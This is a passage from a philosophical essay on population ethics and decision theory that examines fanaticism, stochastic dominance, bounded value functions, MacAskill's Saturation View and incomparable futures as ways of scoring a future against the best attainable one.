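Scale Independence is persuasive mainly to people who think we can measure amounts of value before we consider any gambles. Wilkinson assumes the total view, on which a thousand times as many equally good lives have a thousand times the value. Somebody who thinks value is bounded denies this, because no outcome can have a thousand times the value of one already close to the limit. For them, multiplying the number of lives changes the choice, so they can choose differently at the larger scale without being inconsistent.

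### What happened in the Indus Valley

Wilkinson's last argument uses stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. The principle that we should prefer the dominant gamble is one of the least controversial in decision theory, and even very cautious people can accept it. By itself, the principle can't rank common-sense utopia against a small chance of the best future, because the utopia is more likely to reach modest levels of value and the gamble is more likely to reach high ones.

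Uncertainty about the rest of the world can change this. Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 3,000. You also don't know the total value of everything you can't affect. Measured in lives, your probabilities for that value follow a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, a symmetrical curve with tails so heavy that it has no average. Half the probability lies between −1,000 and 1,000 lives.

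The chance that the world as a whole is worth at least zero is 50.03% if you save one life and 50.04% if you gamble. The gamble also gives a higher chance of reaching every other total, so it stochastically dominates saving the one life. The background is so uncertain that one extra life barely changes the chance of reaching any particular total.

Suppose that all this uncertainty is about the Indus Valley, home of a Bronze Age civilisation that archaeologists know less about than ancient Egypt. Someone who rejects fanaticism might say that a one-in-a-thousand chance of something, however good, is never better than saving a life for certain. They would presumably still say so after learning exactly how good life in the Indus Valley had been, whatever the answer. But while they remain uncertain, stochastic dominance requires them to judge the gamble better. They know in advance that years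 of research would reverse that judgment, whatever the research found. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

But fanatics have a similar problem. They think the St Petersburg game, with its doubling prizes, is better than any prize they could win from it. Beckstead and Thomas consider two separate games of this kind. Whatever fanatics win in the first, they will want to swap it for a chance to play the second. They know this before the first game starts, but they can't conclude that the second game is better, because the two are identical. So the Indus Valley case doesn't clearly favour fanaticism.

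Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* uses the same mathematics more constructively, proposing stochastic dominance as a general theory of how to choose under uncertainty. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that our uncertainty about how many inhabited planets the universe contains has roughly the shape this mathematics requires. Stochastic dominance would then favour many long shots with chances as low as one in a billion, and probably some with much lower chances.

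This could give the fraction a meaning without assuming expected value theory. If the background value follows a Cauchy distribution a hundred times as wide as the prize, a gamble dominates a sure thing once its expected payoff is about half a percent higher. A future's score, meaning the chance of the best future that is exactly as good, would then nearly equal its share of the best future's good. But when the prize is a future that uses 10^22 stars, the uncertainty would have to be as wide as the value of about a hundred affectable universes. With much less uncertainty, stochastic dominance would leave a wide range of gambles unranked, so a future would have a range of possible scores. That range could also change when astronomers learned something about planets that nobody will ever reach, because the background uncertainty would change.

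### A lottery that is better than itself

In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues against value functions without an upper limit. He assumes an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. For example, the outcomes could be prizes worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. A lottery could then give nothing with probability 1/2, the prize worth 1 with probability 1/4, the prize worth 3 with probability 1/8, the prize worth 9 with probability 1/16, and so on.

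Suppose we now replace every result with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. Instead of nothing, you get a 50% chance of 1; instead of 1, a 50% chance of 3; and instead of 3, a 50% chance of 9. Every replacement is an improvement, so the whole lottery should be better than before.

But the lottery hasn't changed. The chance of winning 1 is half of 1/2, or 1/4. The chance of winning 3 is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and the same holds for every other prize. The lottery is therefore better than itself, which is impossible.

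The proof's other main premise is dominance, the principle that replacing every part of a lottery with something better makes the lottery better. The proof doesn't assume that a value function exists, or even that betterness is complete or transitive. If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, an even weaker version of dominance leads to a contradiction. Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded value. For those who won't, he suggests no longer using probabilities to describe uncertainty. Giving up probabilities would also remove the gambles that define the fraction.

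Several commenters on the post reply that the problem comes from lotteries with infinitely many prizes, whose values grow too fast as their probabilities shrink. We could allow value to be unbounded but exclude such lotteries. The fraction would still work, since its gambles have only two outcomes. A universe with finitely many possible outcomes also can't produce Christiano's lottery. Christiano answers that anyone who thinks value is unbounded should give some probability to facing such a lottery. He also doubts that "unbounded" means much if every decision has only finitely many possible outcomes.

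Infinite prizes create another problem for fanatics. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize is better than any given sure thing, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are very confident, but not certain, that infinite value is impossible. They must divide their resources between building a finite utopia and looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search. They will grow more certain that it is hopeless, but they may never become certain enough to stop.

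Being fairly sure that value is bounded may not be enough to avoid fanaticism. Suppose you give some credence to a bounded view and some to an unbounded one, and you treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on fairly weak assumptions, your own value function must then be a weighted sum of the two:

u = α × u(bounded) + β × u(unbounded), with α and β both above zero.

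However small β is, the sum has no upper limit, so your preferences will be reckless. One way to avoid this is to follow whichever moral view you find most likely and ignore the others. Doing so doesn't change the score that each view gives a future.

### Ignoring tiny chances

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that we should treat very small probabilities as zero. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, the value of a gamble then depends on how finely we describe its outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into countless slightly different ways of spending those years, each with a tiny probability. If we treated all those probabilities as zero, the original 50% chance would be worthless.

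They describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. It sets aside the best and worst outcomes of each gamble, up to some small probability t at each end, and uses them only to break ties. Suppose the value of a certain future is a share f of the best future's value. A gamble with a chance p of the best future and extinction otherwise is exactly as good as that certain future when

p = t + (1 − 2t) × f.

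If t is 0.001%, common-sense utopia scores just over 0.001%. So does an ideal society that fills only the Milky Way, although it uses hundreds of billions of times as many stars. Every future that achieves much less than 0.001% of the best future's value gets nearly the same score.

Tail discounting also does little to protect the intuition about extinction. With the same threshold, a 0.0011% chance of the best future would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. To reject every gamble with a 99.9% risk of extinction, we would need a threshold of at least 0.1%. But tail discounting ignores very unlikely bad outcomes as well as good ones, so a 0.09% risk of human extinction would then matter only as a tie-breaker.

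Christiano objects that ignoring small probabilities makes preferences reverse for no good reason. Suppose you ignore probabilities below 1%, and you prefer a 1.5% chance of an enormous prize to a modest certain one. Now suppose somebody will first toss a coin and, if it lands tails, cancel whichever option you chose. The chance of the enormous prize falls to 0.75%, so you ignore it and prefer the modest prize, although the coin affects both options equally. This violates the independence axiom, so we can no longer rank gambles by their average scores.

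### Can risk aversion help?

Economists usually represent risk aversion with a utility function that rises more slowly as the payoff grows. The fraction keeps its meaning under this approach, because it still compares gambles by an average, but of utilities instead of amounts. The value function in the fraction's definition is already a utility function of this kind. Risk aversion raises the score of common-sense utopia, but it rules out fanaticism only if utility has an upper limit.

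The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory separates how good outcomes are from how much risk someone will accept. A function r turns each probability into a weight. If extinction has a utility of zero, a gamble that leads to the best future with probability p and to extinction otherwise is worth r(p) times the best future's utility. For example, if r(p) = p², a 10% chance of the best future is worth 1% of its utility.

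A future with 1% of the best future's utility could then score either 1%, the ratio of their utilities, or 10%, because a 10% chance of the best future is exactly as good. Both scores are well defined. We can use the 10% score to work out which simple gambles the future is better than, but we can't average such scores to rank more complicated gambles. The 1% score has to be defined in some way other than the simple rule that a future's score is the probability of the best future in an equally good gamble.

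The theory doesn't avoid fanaticism either if utility is unbounded, because the weight r(p) it gives to any probability p above zero is also above zero. It could justify refusing a 99.9% risk of extinction on a linear view with 10^22 stars, but only with extraordinary caution. If r(p) is a power of p, the exponent has to be at least 7.3. A 50% chance would then get a weight of only 0.6%, which implies that saving one person for certain is better than a 50% chance of saving 100.

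### Two meanings of "twice as good"

Calling one future twice as good as another could mean that it contains twice as much good, or that a 50% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, is exactly as good as the other future for certain. Beckstead and Thomas draw a similar distinction between two ways of understanding expected value theory. On one, there are independent facts about how much better some outcomes are than others, and the theory applies to those facts. On the other, which they find in Broome's work, "how much better" is at best ambiguous until the theory gives it a meaning.

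The two readings agree for anyone who accepts expected value theory and thinks it should average amounts of good. Someone who rejects the theory can keep the first reading and drop the second. They can say that common-sense utopia contains only 10^-22 of the attainable good and still think it's far better than a gamble that yields the best future only if 73 coin tosses all land heads. These views are consistent because, for them, the score isn't a claim about gambles.

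But then they need another source for the scale. They can count lives if all that matters is the number of equally happy lives, but it isn't clear what to count if knowledge, friendship and beauty matter too. They might say that two identical galaxies contain twice as much good as one, but anyone who values diversity could reasonably disagree.

Someone who rejects the coin tosses also can't adopt MacAskill's comparison between improving the future and preventing extinction without further argument. That comparison assumes that we should average value across possible outcomes. An amount of good isn't automatically something we should average, and someone who rejects the coin tosses has already denied that it is.

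### Better doesn't always mean permissible

Someone can accept the linear view's ranking without being obliged to take the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas are inclined to think that people often ought to choose the better prospect, but they don't assume that this is always so. MacAskill likewise doesn't claim that people should maximise the good whatever the sacrifice or the means, and he mentions special obligations to people alive today.

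This makes the intuition about a 99.9% risk of extinction harder to interpret. People who recoil from that risk may be objecting to somebody imposing it on everyone else. To remove that factor, suppose that nobody chooses, and some natural process will either bring about common-sense utopia for certain or give humanity a 0.1% chance of the best future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Anyone who still hopes for the utopia must either give it a score above 0.1% or deny that scores measure the worth of gambles.

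## Does an upper bound on value make the fraction well behaved?

People often adopt an upper bound on value to avoid fanaticism, and it also solves some of the problems that heavy tails cause for the fraction. If no future can be worth more than 1, every gamble between good futures has a finite expected value, and even a future with infinitely many happy people can have a score. But likely futures could still be worth far less than the bound.

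### Where the bound starts to bite

The simplest example is bounded total utilitarianism. Forethought defines it as adding up everyone's wellbeing, as ordinary total utilitarianism does, and then applying a function that always rises but never passes some limit. One such function is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out towards 1:

V = tanh(W/W₀)

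Here W is total wellbeing, and W₀ sets how much wellbeing it takes for the curve to start flattening. Suppose W is 0 for extinction and 1 for common-sense utopia, and the best feasible future contains so much more wellbeing than W₀ that its value is almost exactly 1. Common-sense utopia then scores 0.76 if W₀ is 1, about 0.1 if W₀ is 10, and about 0.01 if W₀ is 100.

If W₀ were 10^22, roughly the number of stars humanity could reach, even a future with a common-sense utopia around every one of those stars would be worth only 0.76. A future with a single such utopia would score about 1.3 × 10^-22, hardly more than on a linear view.

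Assuming that value is bounded doesn't determine W₀, so we have to choose it by asking which gambles are worth taking. Common-sense utopia is mostly great only if W₀ is below about 1.8. The intuition that no future is worth a 99.9% risk of extinction is a much weaker constraint, since it is consistent with any W₀ up to about 1,000, where common-sense utopia scores only 0.1%.

W₀ can also be too low. If everything humanity has achieved so far had a W of five times W₀, its value would already be 99.99% of the limit. Forethought points out that the huge size of the future would then no longer be a reason to protect it.

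To see what a bound does to a heavy tail, take the power law with an index of 1/2, whose average is infinite. Suppose the worst surviving future has a W of 1, so the median has a W of 4 and the 99.99th percentile a W of 100 million. Here are the scores after we apply tanh:

| W₀ | Median future's score | Average score | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 96% | 100% |
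| 100 | 4% | 18% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004% | 0.19% | 0.13% |

With the bound, the average score exists and the choice of percentile matters much less. Without the bound, moving the benchmark to the 99.9th percentile would make scores a hundred times lower, but here it leaves the first three rows unchanged. The scores now depend on W₀ instead, and once W₀ is large enough, each hundredfold increase in it cuts the chance of a mostly-great future by a factor of ten.

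### Does a large universe straighten the curve?

W could be the total wellbeing in the universe, or only what humanity adds to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think bounding the value of the whole universe is more natural, but they argue that such a bound would make little difference in practice. The universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and a small enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight. The scores would then be nearly the same as on a linear view, and mostly-great futures would be just as rare.

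This is true of some curves but not others. Suppose common-sense utopia adds 1 to the universe's wellbeing and the best feasible future adds 1,000. On a linear view, common-sense utopia scores 0.001. Here is its score on three bounded curves, first in an otherwise empty universe and then in one that already contains a million units of wellbeing:

| Value function | Empty background | Background of a million |
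|---|---|---|
| W/(1 + W) | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| tanh(W) | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 1 − e^(−W) | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The first curve behaves as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect. At a million, adding another 1,000 reduces its slope by only 0.2%, so the curve is almost straight there. But the slope of 1 − e^(−W) falls by 63% each time W rises by 1, however large W already is, so a large background makes the curve very flat but no straighter. The same happens with tanh, Forethought's example of a bounded function, and there the large background even raises the score of common-sense utopia.

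If value is 1 − e^(−W), the score does not depend on the background, because the gain from adding c to a background of b is e^(−b) × (1 − e^(−c)). The factor e^(−b) is the same for every option, so it cancels when we divide one gain by another.

This also partly answers another of Forethought's objections, that on bounded views the best action today can depend on how well ancient societies or aliens fared. When outcomes are certain, all three curves rank them by total wellbeing, so their wellbeing can only affect choices between gambles. With 1 − e^(−W), it doesn't affect those choices either, as long as our choices don't change it.

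However, 1 − e^(−W) has the serious drawback of falling exponentially as W drops below zero. If W is −10, the value is about −22,000. Because the function is bounded above by 1, a one-in-10,000 chance of that outcome would outweigh any good outcome, even a guaranteed one.

### When bounded views become linear

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give a general condition for this kind of convergence. If enough people exist whom our choices can't affect, a non-additive view that meets the condition will agree with an additive view, which values a world by adding up a separate contribution from each life.

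Let Z be this background population and X the people we might add. Work out how much value X adds, multiply by a scaling factor s that depends only on the size of Z, and let Z grow while its average wellbeing, or the whole distribution of its wellbeing, stays the same:

limit, as Z grows, of [V(X + Z) − V(Z)] × s(size of Z).

If this limit is additive, meaning that two groups together count for the sum of what each counts for alone, then the original view converges with the additive one. The two views come to agree about which options are better and about the relative sizes of the differences, and the fraction depends on these relative sizes.

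If the background has a positive average, W/(1 + W) passes this test. The value of X shrinks with the square of the background's size, and after we correct for that, it is proportional to X's wellbeing, w. The function 1 − e^(−W) fails because its corrected value is 1 − e^(−w), which is not proportional to w. A group with one unit of wellbeing counts for 0.63, but two such groups together count for 0.86, which is less than the 1.26 that proportionality would give.

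Average utilitarianism, which judges a world by the average wellbeing of everyone in it, also passes. If the background average is c, adding a group changes the overall average by

(the group's total wellbeing − c × its size) / (the new total population).

In a very large population, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the comparison between options reduces to a critical-level view with critical level c.

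How many background lives this takes depends on the size of the futures we compare. Suppose the background average is zero, one future contains 10^17 people and another 10^18, and everyone in both has a wellbeing of 2. With 10^13 background lives, both futures raise the overall average to almost 2, so the smaller is more than 99.9% as good as the larger. With 10^20 background lives, the smaller is about 10% as good, as it would be on a linear view.

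Both background figures come from Tarsney and Thomas's estimates of past life on Earth. They get about 10^13 by counting mammals since the dinosaurs, weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, and at least 10^20 by counting every vertebrate equally. Whether the smaller future is near-best or far from mostly great therefore depends on how much weight we give animals such as fish. They add that the whole universe is probably at least a hundred times larger than the part we can reach, so if life is common, the true background could be much larger.

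Under bounded total utilitarianism, the scores depend on the background's total wellbeing rather than its size. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that if most background lives are small, short-lived animals, their average wellbeing is probably close to zero and may be negative. If the total is exactly zero, W/(1 + W) gives the same scores as in an empty universe. If the total is −1,000, common-sense utopia scores practically nothing on the tanh curve compared with a future that adds 1,000, even lower than on a linear view.

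Tarsney and Thomas also discuss a published view that doesn't converge with any ordinary additive view. Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person's wellbeing a fixed fraction of the weight of the previous person's. If enough people already exist at a wellbeing of 100, it is better on this view to add two people at 99 than one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 comes after so many others that their wellbeing gets almost no weight.

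### Counting only humanity's difference

To keep the background from affecting the score, we could apply the bound to the difference humanity makes and ignore everything else. With a W₀ of 1, common-sense utopia then scores 0.76 regardless of how many aliens there are.

A view that puts a bound on the value of the difference humanity makes can prefer an option that is worse for the universe. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain 0 or 10 units of wellbeing. The first option adds 1 either way, so the total is equally likely to be 1 or 11. The second adds 11.5 if the rest contains 0 and subtracts 8.5 if it contains 10, so the total is equally likely to be 11.5 or 1.5. The second option stochastically dominates the first, but applying tanh to humanity's difference gives the first an expected value of 0.76 and the second about 0.

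A related proposal is to count only what lies in our causal future. Tarsney and Thomas show that this can bring people with the same values into conflict. Suppose Alice and Bob both want to maximise average wellbeing in their own causal futures. Alice must create either one person now with wellbeing 0 or one person later with wellbeing −1. Bob then creates either three people with wellbeing 5 or one with wellbeing 6.

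If Alice creates the person at 0, that life will be over when Bob chooses, so he will ignore it and create the person at 6, making Alice's average 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob will create the three people at 5 to dilute the bad life, and the average will be 3.5. Alice therefore creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

### One bad star system in 10^22

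Even if we accept a low bound on humanity's difference, we still have to decide how goods and bads combine. Let G be the total amount of good and B the total amount of bad, with W₀ equal to 1. We can apply the bound to each separately or to the balance:

separate: V = tanh(G) − tanh(B)

joint: V = tanh(G − B)

Suppose a civilisation fills 10^22 star systems, and all of them are wonderful except one, which is as bad as common-sense utopia is good. On the separate view, the goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the bads −0.76, so the future is worth only 0.24, which is too little to count as mostly great.

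Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that separate views are fussy too, because under these views a future must contain essentially no bads to score well. This conclusion assumes that a best feasible future has none. If even the 99.99th-percentile future contains half a star system's worth of bads, the benchmark falls to 0.54 and our civilisation's score rises to 44%.

If the benchmark future contains ten star systems' worth of bads, it is about four billionths of the way from extinction to the upper limit. A future with eleven star systems' worth would then score 14%, although both futures are vast and almost entirely wonderful. On this view, both are also barely better than extinction.

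Raising the bound would make the view more tolerant of bad star systems. A future with a hundred billion of them can be mostly great only if W₀ is at least 1.8 × 10^11. But common-sense utopia would then score about 5 × 10^-12, so the view would keep little of the intuition that made a low bound attractive.

On the joint view, the civilisation scores practically 100% with one bad star system. It would also score practically 100% if 49% of the star systems were bad, because the surplus of good ones would still be enormous.

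Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a tiny change can also greatly alter a future's score on a joint view. Suppose a million galaxies of goods exactly balance a million galaxies of bads, so the future has the same value as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star raises its score to 76%, and adding one equally bad star system instead lowers it to −76%. It seems strange that one star could matter so much in a future with two million galaxies.

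A linear view also implies that the extra utopia adds as much value here as it would if nothing else existed. This seems less strange because one utopia is then a tiny part of what is attainable in either case. Tipping therefore follows from assuming both that only the balance matters and that one solar system is enough to get most of the way to the best attainable future.

### How bad can a future be?

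All of these tanh views also limit how bad a future can be, which is harder to believe than a limit on how good it can be. Forethought imagines a "common-sense infernotopia" that uses the resources of the solar system to keep a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. Suppose a new technology would either end civilisation painlessly before this began or make the inferno ten times larger. If an inferno ten times as large is ten times as bad, we should want the technology only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. On the tanh curve with W₀ = 1, a 24% chance is enough, because the smaller inferno is worth −0.76 and the larger one −1.

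Forethought finds it at least fairly plausible that the larger inferno is ten times as bad, and concludes that value has no lower bound. If value is bounded above but not below, the scale becomes extremely lopsided. If a common-sense utopia is near the top of the scale, a future that used every reachable star for suffering would be worth about −10^22. If the chance of such a future is more than about one in 10^22, humanity's survival has negative expected value.

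If that chance were one in a billion, the average surviving future would score about −10^13. The scores of individual futures would not change, and most futures might be near-best. But making good futures better could not raise the average by more than about 1, so nearly all the expected value would depend on preventing the worst futures. Extinction would also prevent them, so Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that the easygoing joint view may favour extinction. They acknowledge that this might not follow if aliens would settle this part of the universe in our absence and were more likely than humans to make it terrible.

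### A limit set by variety

One reason to put a limit on total wellbeing, which can otherwise seem arbitrary, is that there may be only so many different kinds of good experience. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill that grew out of his work with Christian Tarsney, offers this reason.

MacAskill compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead excellent and very different lives. In Homogeneity, the same number of people are all exact copies of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but almost all prominent theories of population ethics imply that it is worse. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off person would be an improvement. The improved world would have as many people at each level of wellbeing as Homogeneity, so on these theories the two would be equally good.

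On the Saturation View, every kind of experience has a place in a landscape, and similar kinds are close together. Each experience adds its wellbeing to its own place and to places nearby. The value at each place rises with the amount of wellbeing there but flattens towards a limit. The value of the world is the sum of these values across the landscape, with bad experiences counted in the same way and subtracted.

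MacAskill illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. The centre cell is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad, which affect only that cell. Every other experience spreads its wellbeing equally over its own cell and all neighbouring cells, including diagonal ones. Wellbeing x in a cell is worth x/(x + 1), so no cell can be worth more than 1 and no world more than 9.

Suppose a corner cell has two experiences, worth 3 and 5. Together they add 2 units to each of four cells. An experience worth 6 in the edge cell next to it adds 1 unit to each of six cells, including those four. Four cells now have 3 units and are worth 0.75 each, and two have 1 unit and are worth 0.5 each, for a total of 4. An experience worth −4 in another corner adds one negative unit to each of four cells, which subtracts 2 and leaves the world with a value of 2.

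In this example, a universe of identical blissful minds can fill at most six of the nine cells, so its value is at most 67% of the maximum. If the minds' experience belongs in a corner, the limit is four cells, or 44%. A universe of barely good experiences can fill only the centre cell, so its limit is 11%. MacAskill uses these limits to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any wonderful population, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better.

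The 67% is high only because the grid is so small. MacAskill thinks a realistic landscape would need at least trillions of trillions of cells. Suppose there are 10^24 cells, each experience reaches nine of them, and bringing a cell halfway to its limit takes about 10^36 copies of an experience, the figure MacAskill uses to show how slowly the curve might flatten.

The score of a universe of identical minds, measured against the best way of spreading the same number of experiences over the landscape, then depends on that number. If the curve has the same shape as in the small grid, a universe with 10^34 experiences scores about 99%, since nothing is close to saturated. With 10^38, the number of simulated people Bostrom thought the Virgo Supercluster could support at one time, it scores about 1%. With 10^60, it scores about 10^-23.

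In a follow-up to *The Saturation View*, MacAskill points out that even a future full of joyful and very diverse human-like lives could achieve only a small fraction of possible value if most of the landscape consists of experiences that only alien or artificial minds could have. He concludes that eutopia is a very narrow target if the view is right.

The Saturation View rules out fanaticism in principle, because a certain future is better than any gamble whose chance of success is below that future's share of the maximum value. But with the same figures, common-sense utopia's hundred billion people would have only about 10^-27 of the value of 10^38 people with varied experiences, the same fraction as on a linear view. The Saturation View therefore does not support the intuition that common-sense utopia is already close to the best future.

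### Why not a logarithm?

Returns can diminish without value having an upper bound, just as a logarithm rises more and more slowly but without limit. MacAskill argues that value is bounded because there is only so much of the landscape to fill, but this also requires the value at each place to be limited. For that he relies on the intuition that some large and varied worlds are better than any number of copies of a single experience, however good.

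Whether the curve is bounded matters for the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill describes a world with 10^49 experiences, each worth 10, in each of the eight outer cells. If the value of a cell were the natural logarithm of 1 + x, this world would be worth about 1,035. A population of 10^453 barely good experiences, each worth 0.001, would be better even if it filled only the centre cell. With MacAskill's bounded curve, no number of barely good experiences in that cell would be better than the first world.

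MacAskill admits that the view's structure can be defended partly by its results. The view also doesn't avoid every version of the Repugnant Conclusion. If we count experiences rather than whole lives, "rollercoaster" lives, in which intense joys barely outweigh intense suffering, can be as varied as we like. So a large enough population of such lives could be better than one of uniformly wonderful lives, although he doesn't find this repugnant.

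### Who benefits from variety?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. *The Reified Referent*, another critique of the view, holds that a change can't improve the world unless some individual gains from it, though it allows that variety may be useful for other reasons.

MacAskill replies that this objection would also rule out any value in nature, art or knowledge beyond what they do for people. He also appeals to choices within a single life. Most of us wouldn't want to repeat our best moment forever, even if we would never get bored. Each less wonderful moment could have been better, but the life as a whole is richer. If the boundaries between people aren't morally fundamental, we should judge the universe the same way.

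The comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone who chooses a varied life gets to live it, whereas nobody lives through all the lives in Variety. MacAskill answers by treating all beings as parts of one collective person, but people who accept Thornley's objection are unlikely to agree with that.

We might doubt that identical minds could be so well off even if we don't value variety for its own sake. A commenter on MacAskill's post suggests that friendship with a copy of yourself may be worth less than friendship with someone different. The best uniform universe would then consist of copies of whole communities, perhaps of an improved Earth, which seems much less bleak than endless copies of one mind.

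### When distant lives fill the landscape

On the Saturation View, the value of a new experience depends on which other experiences exist, including those of ancient Egyptians and distant aliens. Views with this feature are called non-separable. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* explains that on such views, which of two additions to a population is better can depend on who is already in it.

In the nine-cell example, suppose aliens have already created so many copies of one blissful edge experience that its six cells are almost full. If humanity creates the same experience, it adds almost nothing and scores about 0%, whereas it would have scored 67% in an empty universe. If humanity creates the experience on the opposite edge instead, it can fill the three remaining cells and score nearly 100%.

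MacAskill accepts this dependence, since variety can't matter unless it matters what else exists. He argues that the dependence is milder than on other non-separable views. If the experiences of two populations reach no common cells, their combined value is exactly the sum of their separate values, and each experience reaches only a tiny part of a realistic landscape. Ancient Egypt would matter to our choices only if we were about to create something very similar. MacAskill thinks it would be natural to prefer something new if perfect replicas of Ancient Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times.

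An upper bound on value doesn't help if the universe is infinite and varied enough to contain every kind of experience infinitely many times. Each kind of experience then already contributes as much value as it can, so nothing humanity does can change the value of the world. The best feasible future adds zero, just as extinction does, so the fraction is zero divided by zero.

One of MacAskill's responses is to accept that such a world can't be improved. He leans towards instead measuring the amounts with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities. A good experience then still makes a full cell better by an infinitely small amount, and dividing one such gain by another can give an ordinary number. With the curve x/(x + 1), the ratio of two gains in the same infinitely full cell is almost exactly the ratio of the wellbeing added, so the score in that cell would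 be the same as on a linear view.

### Cheap suffering

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against the view is how it treats very bad worlds. If suffering saturates as happiness does, more suffering of a familiar kind hardly matters once there is enough of it. In the nine-cell example, suppose a corner experience has already put a million negative units into each of four cells. Doubling this suffering lowers the world's value by only about 0.000002. One mild pleasure worth 0.0001, in an otherwise empty centre cell, would outweigh the added suffering.

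MacAskill replies that any view with a lower limit on value has similar implications if it ranks gambles by expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain an enormous amount of suffering. You can do nothing, or you can act, which adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If the second case already contains enough suffering, a lower limit implies that you should act.

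Letting suffering add up without limit would bring back fanaticism about preventing it. A guarantee of a billion galaxies of suffering could then be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss combined with a minuscule chance of some vast number of barely bad lives. MacAskill suggests keeping the lower limit but making it astronomically large, so that further suffering would count for little only after an astronomical number of near-copies. He concedes that the problem would remain in principle.

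## What if futures cannot all be placed on one scale?

The bounded and unbounded views discussed so far disagree about how much better one future is than another, but they mostly assume that we can compare any two futures. That assumption is hard to believe for some pairs of good futures.

Imagine two futures, the Garden and the Voyage. In the Garden, ten billion people live on a restored Earth for a million years, in close communities with a great tradition of art. In the Voyage, artificial minds spread across the galaxy and learn almost everything there is to know, but live more solitary lives. Suppose you have considered both for a long time and don't think either is better.

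The Garden and the Voyage don't seem to be equally good. If they were, giving everyone in the Garden one more happy day would make it better than the Voyage, and it's hard to believe that one day would be enough to do that.

The philosopher Ruth Chang makes the same argument about artists in *The possibility of parity* (2002). She points out that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and that even a slightly more creative Mozart wouldn't clearly be more creative than Michelangelo.

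One reply is that the Voyage may be much better or much worse than the Garden, and we can't tell which. An extra day would then hardly change the odds that the Voyage is better. This is plausible for futures, which nobody knows in detail, but less plausible for two drinks you have just tasted, because you presumably know how much you liked them.

Chang also thinks that Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared. *Parity of Value* (2007), a blog post about the argument, introduces Talentlessi, a very bad composer who is clearly less creative than either of them. We can imagine a chain of composers from Talentlessi to Mozart, each slightly more creative than the last. If such small steps can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Michelangelo is comparable with everyone in the chain, including Mozart. Chang concludes that the two are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse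 and equally good. The weak point is the premise about small steps, since removing one grain at a time can also turn a heap of sand into a few grains.

It makes little difference to the fraction whether the Garden and the Voyage are on a par or can't be compared at all, because completeness fails in both cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes this problem from a milder one, in which options can be ranked but the differences between them can't be measured. You might be sure that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal but find it meaningless to say how much better. If a moral view only ranks futures, we can't use it to express a future's value as a fraction of the best attainable future's value, even if it ranks every pair.

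### Several best futures

A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile, and finding a percentile requires ranking futures. Suppose half of all surviving futures resemble the Garden and half resemble the Voyage, and we can rank futures within each group but not across groups. Then no future is better than more than half of the others, so none reaches the 99.99th percentile.

We could instead call a future a best feasible future if at most 0.01% of the others are better. The best 0.02% of Gardens and the best 0.02% of Voyages would both qualify, and we would have no basis for choosing one over the other as the benchmark. This definition also becomes easier to meet as the number of groups grows. With ten thousand equally likely groups, at most one future in ten thousand could be better than any given future, so every surviving future would count as a best feasible future, even the worst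 in its group.

Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside without calling them unreasonable. They leave for further work how much incomparability there is and how it would affect their argument.

### An interval instead of a number

A future's score is the chance of the benchmark in a gamble that is as good as that future. If the future is incomparable with some gambles, there may be no equally good gamble, and so no score. For example, the future might be better than a gamble with a 1% chance of the benchmark, worse than one with a 90% chance, and incomparable with one with a 40% chance.

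Decision theorists have had doubts about completeness from the start. Von Neumann and Morgenstern very much doubted that it was an appropriate assumption. Robert Aumann, who developed expected utility theory without it in 1962, found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recount in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*.

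The standard repair is to replace the single value function with a set of them. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an average:

X is at least as good as Y if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every u in the set.

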